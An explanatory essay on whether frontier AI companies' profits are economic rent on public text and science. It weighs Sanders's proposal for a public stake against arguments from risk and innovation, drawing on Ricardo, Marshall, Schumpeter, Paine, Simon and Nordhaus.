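# Are the profits of frontier AI companies economic rents on public text and science?

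## What economic rent is and what goes into a frontier model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, by training them on text that billions of people wrote. The American senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026) that a public resource should bring wealth to the public, and has proposed a law that would move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. Opponents reply that he confuses information anyone can find with the entrepreneurial and technical work that makes it productive, as *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* argues on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market.

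The dispute is about economic rent, though Sanders does not use the term. Economic rent is income above what it takes to bring an input or an activity into use. If AI profits are mostly rent, the public could claim a large share and the companies would still build the models. If the prospect of those profits is what persuaded people to build the models, claiming a share would weaken the incentive to build more.

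### Ricardo's three plots

The classic account of economic rent is David Ricardo's explanation, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), of why farmers pay landlords for soil that no landlord made. Imagine that three plots yield 100, 80 and 60 bushels of wheat, and that each costs the equivalent of 60 bushels to farm, including seed, tools, wages and an ordinary profit for the farmer. (Ricardo's own plots gave 100, 90 and 80 quarters; wider gaps make the arithmetic easier to follow.) The worst plot only covers its cost, so nobody will pay rent for it. A farmer on the middle plot can pay 20 bushels in rent and still do as well as the farmer on the worst plot, and a farmer on the best plot can pay 40. Because farmers compete for good land, landlords can charge exactly those amounts.

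On this account, rent does not raise the price of bread. The price of wheat has to cover the cost of growing it on the worst land in use, and farmers pay no rent on that land. Ricardo reasoned that if every landlord stopped charging rent, wheat would cost the same and some farmers would be richer.

Rent also depends on the differences in yield between plots, so an improvement that reaches every producer equally can make a country richer without raising rent. In another of Ricardo's examples, four equal portions of capital yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters of wheat, and the rent is 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 quarters. If each yield rises by 25 quarters, the harvest grows from 340 to 440, but the rent is still 60. If people want only the old quantity of wheat, farmers withdraw the least productive portion and rent falls to 30.

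Ricardo reserved the word "rent" for payments for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil". If one of two equally fertile farms has drains and barns, its tenant pays more, but the extra is a return on the capital invested in them.

### Kinds of rent and near-rent

Modern economists make the same distinction more generally. The normal return is the risk-adjusted return an investor must expect before investing. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) count any return above what would induce the activity as rent. In the three-plot example, the 60 bushels of cost include the normal return.

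The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Josh Ryan-Collins, quoted in O'Reilly's *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (2024), instead define rent as any reward larger than the recipient's contribution to creating value. An AI company might earn no rent by Korinek and Lockwood's test, because it needed every dollar of its profit to attract investors, but still earn rent by this one, because writers and scientists it never paid contributed much of the value. When people misunderstand each other about AI profits, they are often using different tests.

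Monopoly rent is income above the competitive level that comes from a lack of rivals. O'Reilly gives the example of a patented drug. When the patent expires, generic makers enter the market and the price drops, which shows how large the rent was.

Innovation profit is the temporary gain of a firm that is first with something new. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter explained it in *The Theory of Economic Development* (English edition 1934) with the power loom. Suppose a country weaves by hand, and someone borrows money to start a business with power looms, on which one worker makes as much cloth as six did before. While the price of cloth still reflects hand weaving, and a loom costs less than the wages of the five workers it replaces, the founder earns a surplus. Then imitators enter the market, output grows, and the price falls until it covers only the new, lower cost.

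Schumpeter's founder supplies no goods or money of their own, only "the will and the action" to combine existing things in a new way. The risk falls on whoever lent the money, not on the founder as founder, and Schumpeter counted a premium for that risk among the costs. Defenders of AI profits who cite risk and invention together are therefore making two claims, and one can be true without the other.

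### Before and after the money goes in

Alfred Marshall observed in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that income from a machine can behave like income from land. Printers will buy a press only if they expect it to earn back its price plus a normal return. Once they have spent the money, it pays to keep printing as long as revenue exceeds running costs. Marshall called this surplus quasi-rent. It resembles rent once the press exists, but printers would not have bought the press without expecting to earn it.

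Marshall used a tax on printing presses to show why this matters. In the short run the tax doesn't affect how much is printed, because the presses already exist and their owners gain nothing by idling them. The state just takes part of what the presses earn. But people won't buy a new press unless they expect a normal profit after the tax. As the old presses wear out, printers replace fewer of them, so printing gets scarcer and its price rises until a new press earns that profit. By then customers bear much of the tax that at first seemed to fall on the owners.

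A trained model resembles the press in that the company has already spent the money on training. To someone who looks only at what happens afterward, any revenue above the cost of running the model looks like rent. A government could take all of that surplus and users would still have the model, but companies would not train some of the models that would have come next.

Risk widens the gap between the two views. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 billion trying to build a leading model, only one can succeed, and investors require an expected return of 10 percent. The winner has to bring in $11 billion, since a one-in-ten chance of $11 billion is worth $1.1 billion. Afterwards, $9.9 billion of that looks like rent, because it exceeds the winner's own outlay and normal return. Beforehand, there was no expected rent, and if investors had foreseen a tax on the $9.9 billion, none of the ten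 companies would have raised its $1 billion.

The same arithmetic limits how much profit the argument from risk can justify. If the winner could expect $20 billion, then $9 billion of it is rent even by the stricter test, because $11 billion would have been enough to get all ten started. Korinek and Lockwood list the difficulty of separating rent from pay for bearing risk among the obstacles to taxing rent, because a high return after the fact may be either, and the odds can't be read from the winner's accounts. Most of the dispute over AI profits depends on whether people judge them from before or after the outcome was known, and on what they think investors expected.

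Economists like taxes on rent because a tax that falls only on income above the normal return does not discourage any worthwhile investment. The American reformer Henry George singled out land because no tax can shrink its supply and because, he argued in *The Proposition Tried by the Canons of Taxation*, a chapter of *Progress and Poverty* (1879), its value comes from the growth of the surrounding community, not from its owner. He gave the example of Egypt, where a tax on date-trees led peasants to cut the trees down, but a tax twice as heavy on the land did not. George would have left patents and copyrights untaxed as rewards for invention and authorship, though he later changed his mind about patents. His present-day followers still distinguish land from things people make. *Quasi-rent*, a glossary entry from advocates of land taxation, warns that confiscating quasi-rents shrinks the supply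 of whatever earns them.

Marshall distinguished income that arises indirectly from the general progress of society from income produced by the owner's own investment, and he discussed city sites as an example of the first kind. Sanders is in effect claiming that much of the profit from AI is also of the first kind, so this category fits his argument better than either land or machines.

### The inputs

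Something is non-rival if one party can use it without leaving less for others. Theorems and novels are non-rival. A chip is rival because while it is training one company's model, it cannot train another's. Non-rival things are not always free or open. For example, a publisher can put a novel behind a paywall. The table lists the main ingredients of a frontier model as rival or non-rival.

| Input | Who made it | Who owns it | Scarce? | Non-rival? |
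|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Anyone who has published, in print or online | Authors and publishers hold copyright in much of it; the rest has no owner | Mostly not, though websites are closing | Yes |
| Licensed data | Journalists, authors, forum users, hired experts | Mostly publishers and platforms | Yes, by contract | Yes |
| User data | Customers of the AI company | In practice the company that collects it | Yes, outside that company | Yes |
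| Published research | Scientists in universities and companies | Nobody owns the ideas, patents aside | No | Yes |
| Open-source software | Volunteers and company engineers | The authors, under licences that let anyone use it | No | Yes |
| Chips | Chip designers and the factories they hire | Mostly cloud providers | Yes | No |
| Power | Generators and grid operators | The same firms, until they sell it | Often, near data centres | No |
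| Staff | Schools, universities, past employers and the people themselves | Nobody; employees sell their time | Yes, at the top | No, though their ideas are |
| Capital | Savers and profitable companies | Shareholders and lenders | Available at a price | No |

Public text is central to Sanders's case, but an argument in Ricardo's book poses a problem for it. Ricardo noted that brewers and dyers constantly use air and water without paying for them or earning a rent on them, because the supply is boundless and open to every rival. If every AI company can read the same web on the same terms, the web gives none of them an edge, and competition should pass its value on to customers. Sanders compares human knowledge with oil, which paid for public funds in Norway and Alaska, but a barrel of oil can be burned only once, while a thousand companies can train on the same encyclopedia. Published science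 is more like Ricardo's other example, the 25 extra quarters on every portion, which raise the whole harvest without changing the differences between portions.

Ricardo added that air would yield rent, as land does, if it came in different qualities, people could appropriate it, and each quality were only moderately abundant. Text may be starting to meet these conditions. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, describe data as non-rival in principle and only partly excludable, since an owner can restrict access but anyone with a copy can copy it again. They add that more and more websites refuse automated collection or its use for AI, and that contamination, such as test questions leaking into training sets, can make data less useful to the next party. Free collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, still limit what sellers of similar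 data can charge.

The owner of licensed data is usually not the person who made it. Reddit, the discussion site, receives about $60 million a year from Google for posts its users wrote. Of 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 7 paid the original creators, and in the other 17 the publisher or platform kept the money. So rent on text can go to publishers and platforms instead of the public or the AI companies.

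Users give AI companies data in exchange for a free or cheap service, under terms that give the company rights over what they type. This data is non-rival, but competitors cannot see it, which makes it the part of the data supply most like a fertile plot of land. Korinek and Lockwood class unique datasets with unimproved land and radio spectrum rights as fixed factors whose rents a government could tax.

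Private companies produced some of the published research behind frontier models. Google's researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and in late 2018 the company released BERT, a working model of that type, for anyone to use. O'Reilly notes that Google then left it to start-ups to explore what chatbots could do. Other companies brought the product to market using research Google had given away, which is close to Schumpeter's story of the founder who recombines what already exists. Open-source software also comes from both companies and volunteers. PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training neural networks, began inside Meta and builds on decades of volunteer work.

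Marshall's treatment of scarcity applies almost directly to AI chips. He imagined a shower of meteoric stones harder than diamond. If they all fell at once and nobody could ever find more, their owners would earn rent in the strictest sense. If the stones were brittle and anyone could fetch more from an endless store at a steady cost, their price would stay close to that cost. If more could be found, but only slowly, owners would earn well above cost until supply caught up. AI chips fit this middle case, because factories can make more but a new factory takes years to build. Marshall also imagined a single owner of every stone, who could earn a large scarcity rent while using each one fully. The owner would earn monopoly rent only by holding back supply to raise the price. An outsider cannot easily tell from high chip prices which kind of rent the seller is earning.

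Power, staff and capital are simpler cases. Electricity used by a data centre cannot also supply a neighbouring factory, and a site that already has a large grid connection can earn a rent much as good land does. A leading researcher works for one laboratory at a time, so the laboratory may pay out part of a model's rent in salaries before it counts as profit. Investors require a normal return on their capital. This return is a cost of the model, just as the farmer's ordinary profit was a cost of the wheat.

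### From chip maker to customer

Money passes along a chain of companies that supply these inputs. Nvidia designs the best-selling AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon buy the chips, house them in data centres and rent out compute, meaning the use of the hardware to perform calculations. Model companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent that compute to train and run their models. They sell access to the models to the public and to other businesses, either by subscription or by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. Many of those businesses build the models into their own products.

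Some firms occupy several links in the supply chain. Google designs its own chips, runs a cloud business and trains the Gemini models. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and Amazon part of Anthropic, so a cloud provider can be both a supplier to a model company and one of its shareholders.

Each firm in the supply chain pays the one before it, so one firm's rent is the next firm's cost. A model company might collect the rent itself, or most of it might go to whoever controls the chips, two links up the chain, in which case the model company could even report a loss. Some of the value can also go to customers. If several companies sell models of similar quality, they bid prices down towards cost, and the value of everything the models absorbed reaches users as consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

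## The view that AI profits are a return on shared human knowledge

Whichever firm in this chain ends up with the money, Bernie Sanders holds that much of it belongs to the public. Sanders set out his argument in the New York Times in June 2026. He writes that AI rests on "our collective intelligence", by which he means books, songs, journalism, computer code, scientific research, conversations and ideas from many generations. He also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has described the source of the models' training as our "collective experience, knowledge" and the "learnings of humanity". As premises and a conclusion, the argument goes like this:

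1. AI models draw their value from knowledge that humanity accumulated over generations.
2. The AI companies did not create this knowledge, and for the most part they took it without permission, acknowledgment or compensation.
3. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth.
4. So the public should share in the wealth from AI, and Sanders proposes to do this by giving it half the stock of the largest AI companies.

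Altman more or less grants the first premise. The second and third are hard to reconcile. Sanders writes that the companies have "essentially" stolen the creative work of millions of people. If so, the work belonged to the people who made it, and the companies should pay them. If the knowledge is instead a public resource, like oil under state land, no particular person owned it and "stolen" is the wrong word. Each description may fit part of the training data, since a recent novel has an owner and Euclid's geometry doesn't. In that case, the companies would owe creators for taking their work and the public for using a shared resource.

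The premises also don't explain why the public's share should be half, or why it should take the form of stock. Someone who supplies wheat to a bakery has a right to payment even in a year when the bakery loses money. If humanity is a supplier, the AI companies owe it something whether or not they earn any rent. Stock would instead make the public an owner, who gains only if the company does well.

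The People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank that defends the plan, lists shared knowledge as the first of Sanders's three rationales. The others are that voting shares would let the government steer the companies, and that dividends would pay for public benefits. Those two would also apply to a company that had written all its own training data, so people can reject the argument from shared knowledge and still support the plan.

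### From Paine's land to Simon's 90 percent

The idea that a shared input gives the public a claim on private wealth is more than two centuries old. Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, applied it to land in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He reasoned that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone, and that farmers, who made it far more productive, deserved the value they added. But nobody could separate the improvements from the soil, so farmers came to own the land as well, and people without land lost their share of it. Paine thought civilisation should leave nobody worse off than if they had been born before it began. He accepted private ownership of land but wanted landowners to pay the community a "ground-rent", through a 10 percent tax on estates when they passed to heirs. The money would give every person 15 pounds at the age of 21 and 10 pounds a year from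 the age of 50.

Later in the pamphlet, Paine extended the argument to other kinds of property. He reasoned that a person alone on an island cannot get rich, so whatever people accumulate beyond what their own hands produce comes from living in society, and they owe part of it back to society.

Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics who helped found the field of artificial intelligence, tried to estimate how much income comes from shared resources. He was responding to the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs's case for a universal basic income, in a text that the blogger archerships reposted as *Herbert Simon, dirty socialist* (2003). Simon called such an income a "patrimony" because the members of a society jointly own many of the physical and intellectual resources that make it productive. After comparing the richest countries with the poorest, he guessed that this social capital produces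 at least 90 percent of income in places like the United States. He thought one could defend a flat income tax of 90 percent on moral grounds, but he suggested 70 percent, which would fund existing government programmes and pay every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. People would keep 30 percent of their income, about three times the share he attributed to their own efforts.

Simon's comparison doesn't show that engineers are responsible for only 10 percent of their income. An engineer who moved from Germany to a very poor country might lose 90 percent of her income, but Germany would also lose a great deal if all its engineers left. When inputs depend on each other, the losses from removing each one can add up to more than the whole.

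Mulligan (2026), in *AI distribution and Shapley value*, applies the Shapley value to this problem, which gives each party its average marginal contribution over every order in which the parties could join. He concludes that the income AI companies deserve is "plausibly small", because others supplied the public data and some of the algorithms. But the answer depends on how one counts the parties. If a model needs both the company's work and the public's text, and is worthless without either, the rule gives each side half, which is also Sanders's figure. If writers, scientists and volunteer programmers count as three separate parties, each indispensable, the company's share for the same model drops to a quarter.

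Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly applied the argument to large fortunes in *Unjust Deserts* (2008). They drew on the economist Robert Solow's 1957 estimate that only about an eighth of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949 came from giving workers more capital. Solow attributed the rest to technical change. Alperovitz and Daly argued that most of this is knowledge built up by earlier generations, so the rich largely owe their fortunes to an inheritance that belongs to everyone. But the share Solow attributed to technical change covers everything that capital did not explain, including inventions whose makers were fully paid at the time.

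Mariana Mazzucato makes the narrower claim that a state which takes early risks should share in the gains when those risks pay off. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she traced the internet, satellite navigation and the touchscreen, all of which the iPhone uses, to government-funded research.

### AI as a new enclosure

Jai Vipra, who writes on AI policy, applies Paine's argument about land to AI. In an English village with open fields, each family had the right to farm some land and to graze animals on land the villagers managed together. Parliament, which consisted largely of landowners, let owners fence off this land, and between 1793 and 1815 they enclosed 8.9 percent of the land in England. The owners promised higher productivity, but one study of land values from 1500 to 1912 estimated a net efficiency gain of at most 3 or 4 percent. Many families lost their living and went to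 work in factories.

It would be natural to say that AI companies have enclosed the world's text. But text is non-rival, so nobody has lost it. The commons in Vipra's argument is people's ability to earn a living with their minds. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the companies are right about what their models will be able to do.
2. Employers will then stop hiring people for intellectual work if their wages exceed the cost of running a model.
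3. Those people will lose a resource that was open to all of them, as the villagers lost their grazing. They may be worse off than the villagers, because factories needed workers and nobody has identified a similar source of new jobs.
4. No law gave the companies permission to do this. They can do it because no law stops them, and such gaps get harder to close as an industry grows around them.
5. Nobody can un-invent the technology, so the remedy is compensation, as it was for Paine.

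In this analogy, the companies' engineers, like Paine's farmers, deserve the return on their skill, but the companies owe everyone a rent on what they enclosed. Vipra would charge the rent on training data and use it to fund a basic income. The proposal treats data only as a stand-in for the ability to earn a living, because almost everyone contributes some and nobody can work out the value of one person's share.

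Although Vipra also accuses the companies of stealing data, the debt in this argument comes from the harm to workers. Companies that put the same number of people out of work would owe the same rent whether they bought, wrote or scraped their training data, and by Paine's test even a company that trained on the entire web would owe nothing if it left nobody worse off. Investors seem to accept the premise about jobs. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, write that a central expectation behind the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic is that businesses will use their models to cut payrolls. If investors are wrong about that, the companies are worth less than their valuations, and by Vipra's reasoning they also owe less.

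### A memo inside Anthropic

Some people inside the industry have made a related case. In the summer of 2021, a few months after Anthropic was founded, a memo titled "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers" circulated among the company's leaders. It became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit brought by authors. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from RadicalxChange, a group that campaigns for new forms of shared ownership, quotes the memo at length.

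The memo's writer observed that large companies were using the labour of many scattered people to train AI, and that they "concentrate the resulting profits while in the long run making the human labor obsolete". If nothing changed, the writer expected AI companies to become more unpopular but keep taking the data, creators to try to wall off their work, and governments to crack down on AI in general. The writer's alternative was to treat each trained model as something like a company, in which the people who supplied the data hold equity in proportion to their contribution, as "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". AI companies would grant the equity voluntarily at first, and it would then become a norm and later a legal right.

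An earlier newsletter, RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026), credited the memo to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The later essay says the memo's author is unknown and attributes only margin notes to Amodei, his co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones. Amodei thought the world might reach such an arrangement anyway, but "not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony". He also saw that collective action problems could prevent it. Jones compared data with farming and forestry, where many small suppliers sell to a few buyers and market structure stops any one buyer from taking all the value.

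So senior people at Anthropic took seriously the idea that suppliers of data should share in profits. Much of the memo's reasoning is about avoiding a backlash, so it is not quite an admission of a debt. In public, however, Anthropic (2023) argued in a copyright filing that training extracts information that copyright does not protect. In its October 2026 prospectus, the company defends its use of training data as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, and also warns investors of copyright liability, according to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, a post on the blog ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026).

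No AI company has adopted the memo's plan. RadicalxChange says this is because no company can afford to pay for data while its competitors train on the same material for free.

Under the memo's plan, a prolific novelist would hold more equity than someone who had never published a word, while Sanders would treat every American alike. RadicalxChange explains this kind of difference by distinguishing a narrow claim, that a company used a particular person's work without paying, from a broad claim, that society as a whole deserves a share. Mazzucato makes a third claim, on behalf of the state that funded the research. Each claim has different weaknesses.

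### Paying authors for their work

Authors have the most concrete grievance. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, give the examples of an artist who can no longer sell new work because a model imitates her style for almost nothing, and a news publisher that loses advertising revenue when people read a model's paraphrase instead of visiting its website.

American courts have so far given authors only part of what they want. According to the June 2025 *Order on Fair Use*, Anthropic built a central library from pirated and purchased books and trained its models on selections from it. The judge ruled that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies for the library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, according to the United States District Court for the Northern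 District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. At that rate the fund covers about 500,000 works. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The money compensates authors for piracy. By the judge's reasoning, Anthropic would have owed them nothing more for training on their books if it had bought one copy of each. The historian Dan Cohen points out that the industry spends far more than the settlement on chips, data centres and salaries, and thinks the deal may have suited Anthropic as well as the authors.

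An obvious objection to writers' claims on AI profits is that many of them have already been paid. Publishers paid novelists, newspapers paid journalists and universities paid professors, while forum users posted for free because they enjoyed it. A student who learns to write by reading novels owes the novelists only the price of the books, and on this view an AI company owes no more. Writers can answer that those prices assumed human readers, and that no student can imitate every novelist at once and sell the result to millions of people. This answer seems good for an artist whose style is imitated, but much weaker for someone who wrote a forum comment in 2009 and has lost nothing.

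Economic rent is an awkward basis for authors' claims, because a payment to authors would itself be rent by the test that Korinek and Lockwood use. People wrote the existing text without expecting any money from AI companies, so paying them now cannot cause it to be written. That doesn't make the payment unfair, but the case for it has to be based on fairness rather than incentives.

New writing is different because people may write less, or publish less openly, if they expect companies to use their work for free. An essay on the law and policy site Lawfare proposes judging payments by whether they lead to more ideas in the long run. Payment encourages people to produce ideas, but later creators also need to use those ideas freely.

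### Paying everyone for inherited knowledge

Every business relies on knowledge it didn't create. Bakers inherited what they know about yeast, and drug companies inherited chemistry. If inherited knowledge creates a debt to the public, they owe one too. Paine and Simon would have agreed. Simon's flat tax would apply equally to all income, including that of AI companies. A special levy on AI needs some further fact about AI to justify it.

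One possible reason to treat AI companies differently from other businesses that use shared knowledge is that they copy the works themselves in enormous quantities. But search engines also copy the web, and copying harms the people who own the works, so this reason supports their claim rather than the public's. Vincent (2026) would presume that AI companies depend on the commons and tax them for it unless they can trace their models' abilities to particular data. Another possible reason is that AI may displace the people whose writing it learned from. That argument needs evidence about jobs, and some of the displaced will never have written anything that a model learned from.

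AI companies might also face less competition than bakers do, and so keep more of the value of what they inherit. That would be a good reason to tax them more heavily, but it rests on their market power, and would apply just as well to a company with a monopoly on something that owed little to human culture.

Defenders of the companies can also argue that the public is repaid by using the products. Anyone can ask a chatbot questions for free, and paying customers presumably value the service at more than its price. How well this answers the claim depends on whether one adds up gains and losses across people. Suppose a translation model is worth $100 a year to each of 1,000 users and costs one translator $40,000 a year in lost work. The public as a whole is $60,000 better off, but the translator is still nearly $40,000 worse off. Paine's test applies to each person separately, so the users'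 gains do not cancel the translator's claim. They do weaken Sanders's broader claim, because he asks for a share for everybody, including the people who gained.

RadicalxChange's essay grew out of a discussion among its supporters, who treated society's right to a share as settled and focused on designing the institutions. That seems premature, because institutions that pay the translator would look very different from institutions that pay everyone the same amount.

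### Paying the public as a funder of research

Taxpayers' claim avoids some of these difficulties. A government that funded a research project can identify the project, its cost and the people who paid for it, so it is clearer who would be owed a return. The usual objection is that governments fund science so that anyone can use it for free, as when a university publishes a theorem, and that they recover the money through taxes on the growth that follows. Mazzucato replies that investors who take early risks normally keep a stake, and that the state collects the same general taxes from successful companies whether or not it backed them.

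Her reply is more persuasive for future spending, where a government can negotiate a stake in advance, than for research it published decades ago without conditions. RadicalxChange suggests starting with countries that are building their own AI systems with public money, because there "the taxpayer is already the investor". It would be hard to justify Sanders's half of the stock on this ground alone, since private companies also paid for important research, including Google's work on the transformer.

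### Americans and everyone else

Sanders bases his claim on the knowledge, creativity and labour "of mankind", but his fund would pay Americans. The People's Policy Project estimates that the plan would transfer more than $1 trillion of stock. Sharing $1 trillion among about 340 million Americans would give each roughly $2,900, compared with roughly $120 each if it were shared among the world's 8.2 billion or so people.

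Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* describes AI as the work of the whole world, with the profits going to a handful of American billionaires, but calls Sanders's tax a reasonable way to compensate for this. Vipra leaves the international question open and notes that Paine's scheme left out Indigenous people in the Americas, whose land claims he did not count. Participants in RadicalxChange's discussion also raised the problem.

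Sanders's comparison with oil is least helpful here. Norway's fund belongs to Norwegians because the oil lies in Norwegian waters, but the text that trained the models came from many countries. The United States has no special claim to a Nigerian novel or a French encyclopedia article.

Simon's argument could supply a better basis for a national dividend, because it concerns what people gain by belonging to a particular society. His 90 percent came from comparing rich countries with poor ones, so it mostly reflects advantages that rich countries have and poor ones lack, such as working institutions and networks of skilled people. On that basis, Americans could claim a return on the courts, universities and capital markets that helped AI companies grow. But because this claim rests on American institutions, it gives Americans no right to the share that belongs to writers in the rest of the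 world.

A practical reply is that the American government is the one with the power to tax American companies, and that paying some of the people with a claim is better than paying none. That may justify collecting the money in the United States, but it doesn't explain why all of it should stay there. Under Sanders's plan, a country with no AI companies would receive nothing, even if its people wrote some of the text.

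## The view that AI profits are the reward for risk and invention

People who reject these claims point out that the text was available to anyone. Common Crawl had been giving away copies of the web for years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and nobody made a fortune from them. The profits came only after companies had spent billions of dollars on chips and salaries, with no assurance of getting it back, and had worked out how to train very large networks and turn them into useful assistants. The free-market think tank R Street rejects Sanders's comparison with oil for this reason in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*. It argues that oil is in the ground whether or not anyone drills for it, but AI systems are "not just there for the taking; they must be created".

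This shows that the companies' work was necessary, but not that the text contributed nothing, because the chips and engineers would have produced no language model without it. When a product needs two inputs, the one added second can seem responsible for the whole result. The argument is stronger when it is based on scarcity. If any company can use the text, but few can raise the money and build a working model, then by Ricardo's reasoning the income goes to those few, and the text earns nothing because it isn't scarce.

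Joseph Schumpeter answered an early version of Herbert Simon's argument in a footnote to *The Theory of Economic Development*. Some of his contemporaries said that an entrepreneur produces nothing and that every product is "the product of the social whole". Schumpeter agreed that nobody can make something unless the conditions for it exist, but thought this explained nothing about how change begins. Similarly, thousands of companies could read the web, but only a few made frontier models out of it. Simon could accept all of this, because he was asking who should share the income from a joint inheritance, and knowing who started the change doesn't settle that.

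### Profit that competitors take away

In Schumpeter's example of the power loom, the founder's profit disappears once imitators arrive. He called such profit "the child and the victim of development", and he refused to count it as rent, wages or a return on capital. On his definition, a surplus that lasts is no longer profit.

Schumpeter gave the example of a planter who switches from sugar cane to cotton while cotton is unusually lucrative. At first the extra income is profit. Then other planters switch too and the price of cotton falls. If the planter still earns more than sugar used to bring in, either the land must suit cotton especially well or land in general must have become more valuable. The surplus is now rent, although the same person receives it from the same field. Schumpeter treated monopolies similarly. Setting up a trust with no competitors is an entrepreneurial act, and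 the founder's profit is the value of the monopoly on the day it begins. The trust's annual earnings after that are monopoly revenue, which he credited to the natural or social forces that keep competitors out.

Schumpeter's theory gives a test for AI companies. If a company's surplus disappears within months unless the company releases a better model, the surplus is innovation profit, which his theory defends. If the company could stop innovating and keep the surplus, because it controls scarce chips or because customers can't easily leave, Schumpeter would have called it rent or monopoly revenue.

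Schumpeter returned to the subject in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), where he explained how profit attracts investment. He argued that capitalism gives a small minority of winners "spectacular prizes much greater than would have been necessary" to get the effort out of them. The prizes also draw in a much larger number of people who earn little or lose money, but who do their utmost because they overrate their chances. He thought this system drew out more effort than a fairer distribution would. He compared it to poker rather than roulette, since skill matters but the winnings aren't proportional to it.

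Schumpeter also admitted that the prizes often include some monopoly gain. He thought a patent or a temporary lead was valuable mainly because it gave a firm time to plan, and that firms with such leads often cut prices anyway. His example was the Aluminum Company of America, for decades the country's only seller of the basic metal. Between 1890 and 1929, the price fell to about 12 percent of its starting level, and output rose from 30 metric tons to 103,400. Competing firms might have cut the price faster, but Schumpeter answered that this assumes they would have been equally good at research.

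Nobody has settled whether the prospect of monopoly would speed up the development of AI by enough to make up for the output lost under monopoly. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which competition among AI producers raises output and, once the government redistributes some of the gains, leaves every worker better off than monopoly does. But the paper leaves the effect on the speed of development to future research.

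Econlib's *The Riddle of Schumpeter* points out that Schumpeter's entrepreneurs were not inventors. A company that takes someone else's technique to market can therefore claim profit from innovation, but not a reward for inventing the technique.

### Five ventures and one winner

Looking only at successful companies exaggerates how profitable an industry is. Suppose five ventures each invest $10 billion in building a frontier model. After five years, one returns $60 billion and the other four return nothing. The winner has made a profit of $50 billion, or 500 percent, and looks like an obvious target for a special tax. But the five together invested $50 billion and got back $60 billion, a gain of 20 percent, or about 3.7 percent a year, which investors could have earned with far less risk.

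If the government took half of the winner's profit, or $25 billion, the group would get back $35 billion of the $50 billion it invested, a loss of 30 percent. Any levy above 20 percent of the winner's profit would leave the group with a loss.

The result depends on the size of the prize. The table shows what the group earns for three amounts the winner might bring in.

| Winner brings in | Group's yearly return, no levy | Group's yearly return, half the winner's profit taxed |
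|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 3.7% | −6.9% |
| $151 billion | 25% | 10% |
| $200 billion | 32% | 16% |

If investors require 10 percent a year, they will accept the levy as long as they expect the winner to bring in at least $151 billion. Below that, the levy stops investment that would otherwise have happened. (When the winner brings in less than about $80 billion, the group falls short of 10 percent even without a levy.)

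The damage comes from taxing the winner and ignoring the losers. A cash-flow tax, which refunds losses, is the standard way around this.

People can also disagree about which failures to count. A defender of AI profits could include every AI company that failed in the past forty years, while a critic could count only the companies that tried to build large language models. The first group has a much lower average return than the second. The relevant failures are the ones investors had in mind when they judged their odds.

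### How much innovators have kept in the past

*Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarizes a 2004 paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. He compared what innovators earn with what everyone else gains from their work. He counted only what he called Schumpeterian profits, meaning profits above the normal return to investment and risk.

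When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, it can lower its price or raise its profit, so changes in prices and profits show who got the benefit. Nordhaus's model has three quantities: how fast innovation raises productivity, the share of the gain that innovators keep in the first year, and how quickly that share fades as patents expire and imitators catch up. Suppose innovation raises productivity by 2 percent a year, innovators keep half the gain at first, and a tenth of their profit fades each year. New innovations then add profit worth 1 percent of sales every year, and total profit from innovation levels off at 10 percent of sales, where the amount fading equals the amount added.

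Nordhaus's actual estimates were much lower. For American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001, he estimated that innovators kept 7 percent of the gain in the first year and that this share fell by 20 percent a year. Of each dollar of yearly benefit, an innovator keeps 7 cents at first and a little over 2 cents by the sixth year, while everyone else goes on benefiting. Over the life of an innovation, the innovator's share comes to about 2.2 percent. This low estimate fits the returns of American non-financial corporations, which averaged 5.9 percent after tax over forty years. That is close to their cost of capital and leaves little room for innovation profit. A revised version, Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the gain.

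Boudreaux (2014), in *Nordhaus on the Sharing of the Benefits of Market-Driven Innovation*, argues that successful entrepreneurs have already given other people far more than they kept, because society pays $2.20 for every $100 of benefit from innovation. He asks why people who worry about unequal incomes don't worry about unequal contributions, since those who never take a risk benefit greatly from innovation and pay very little for it. By this reasoning, an AI company that makes its owners rich owes the public nothing further.

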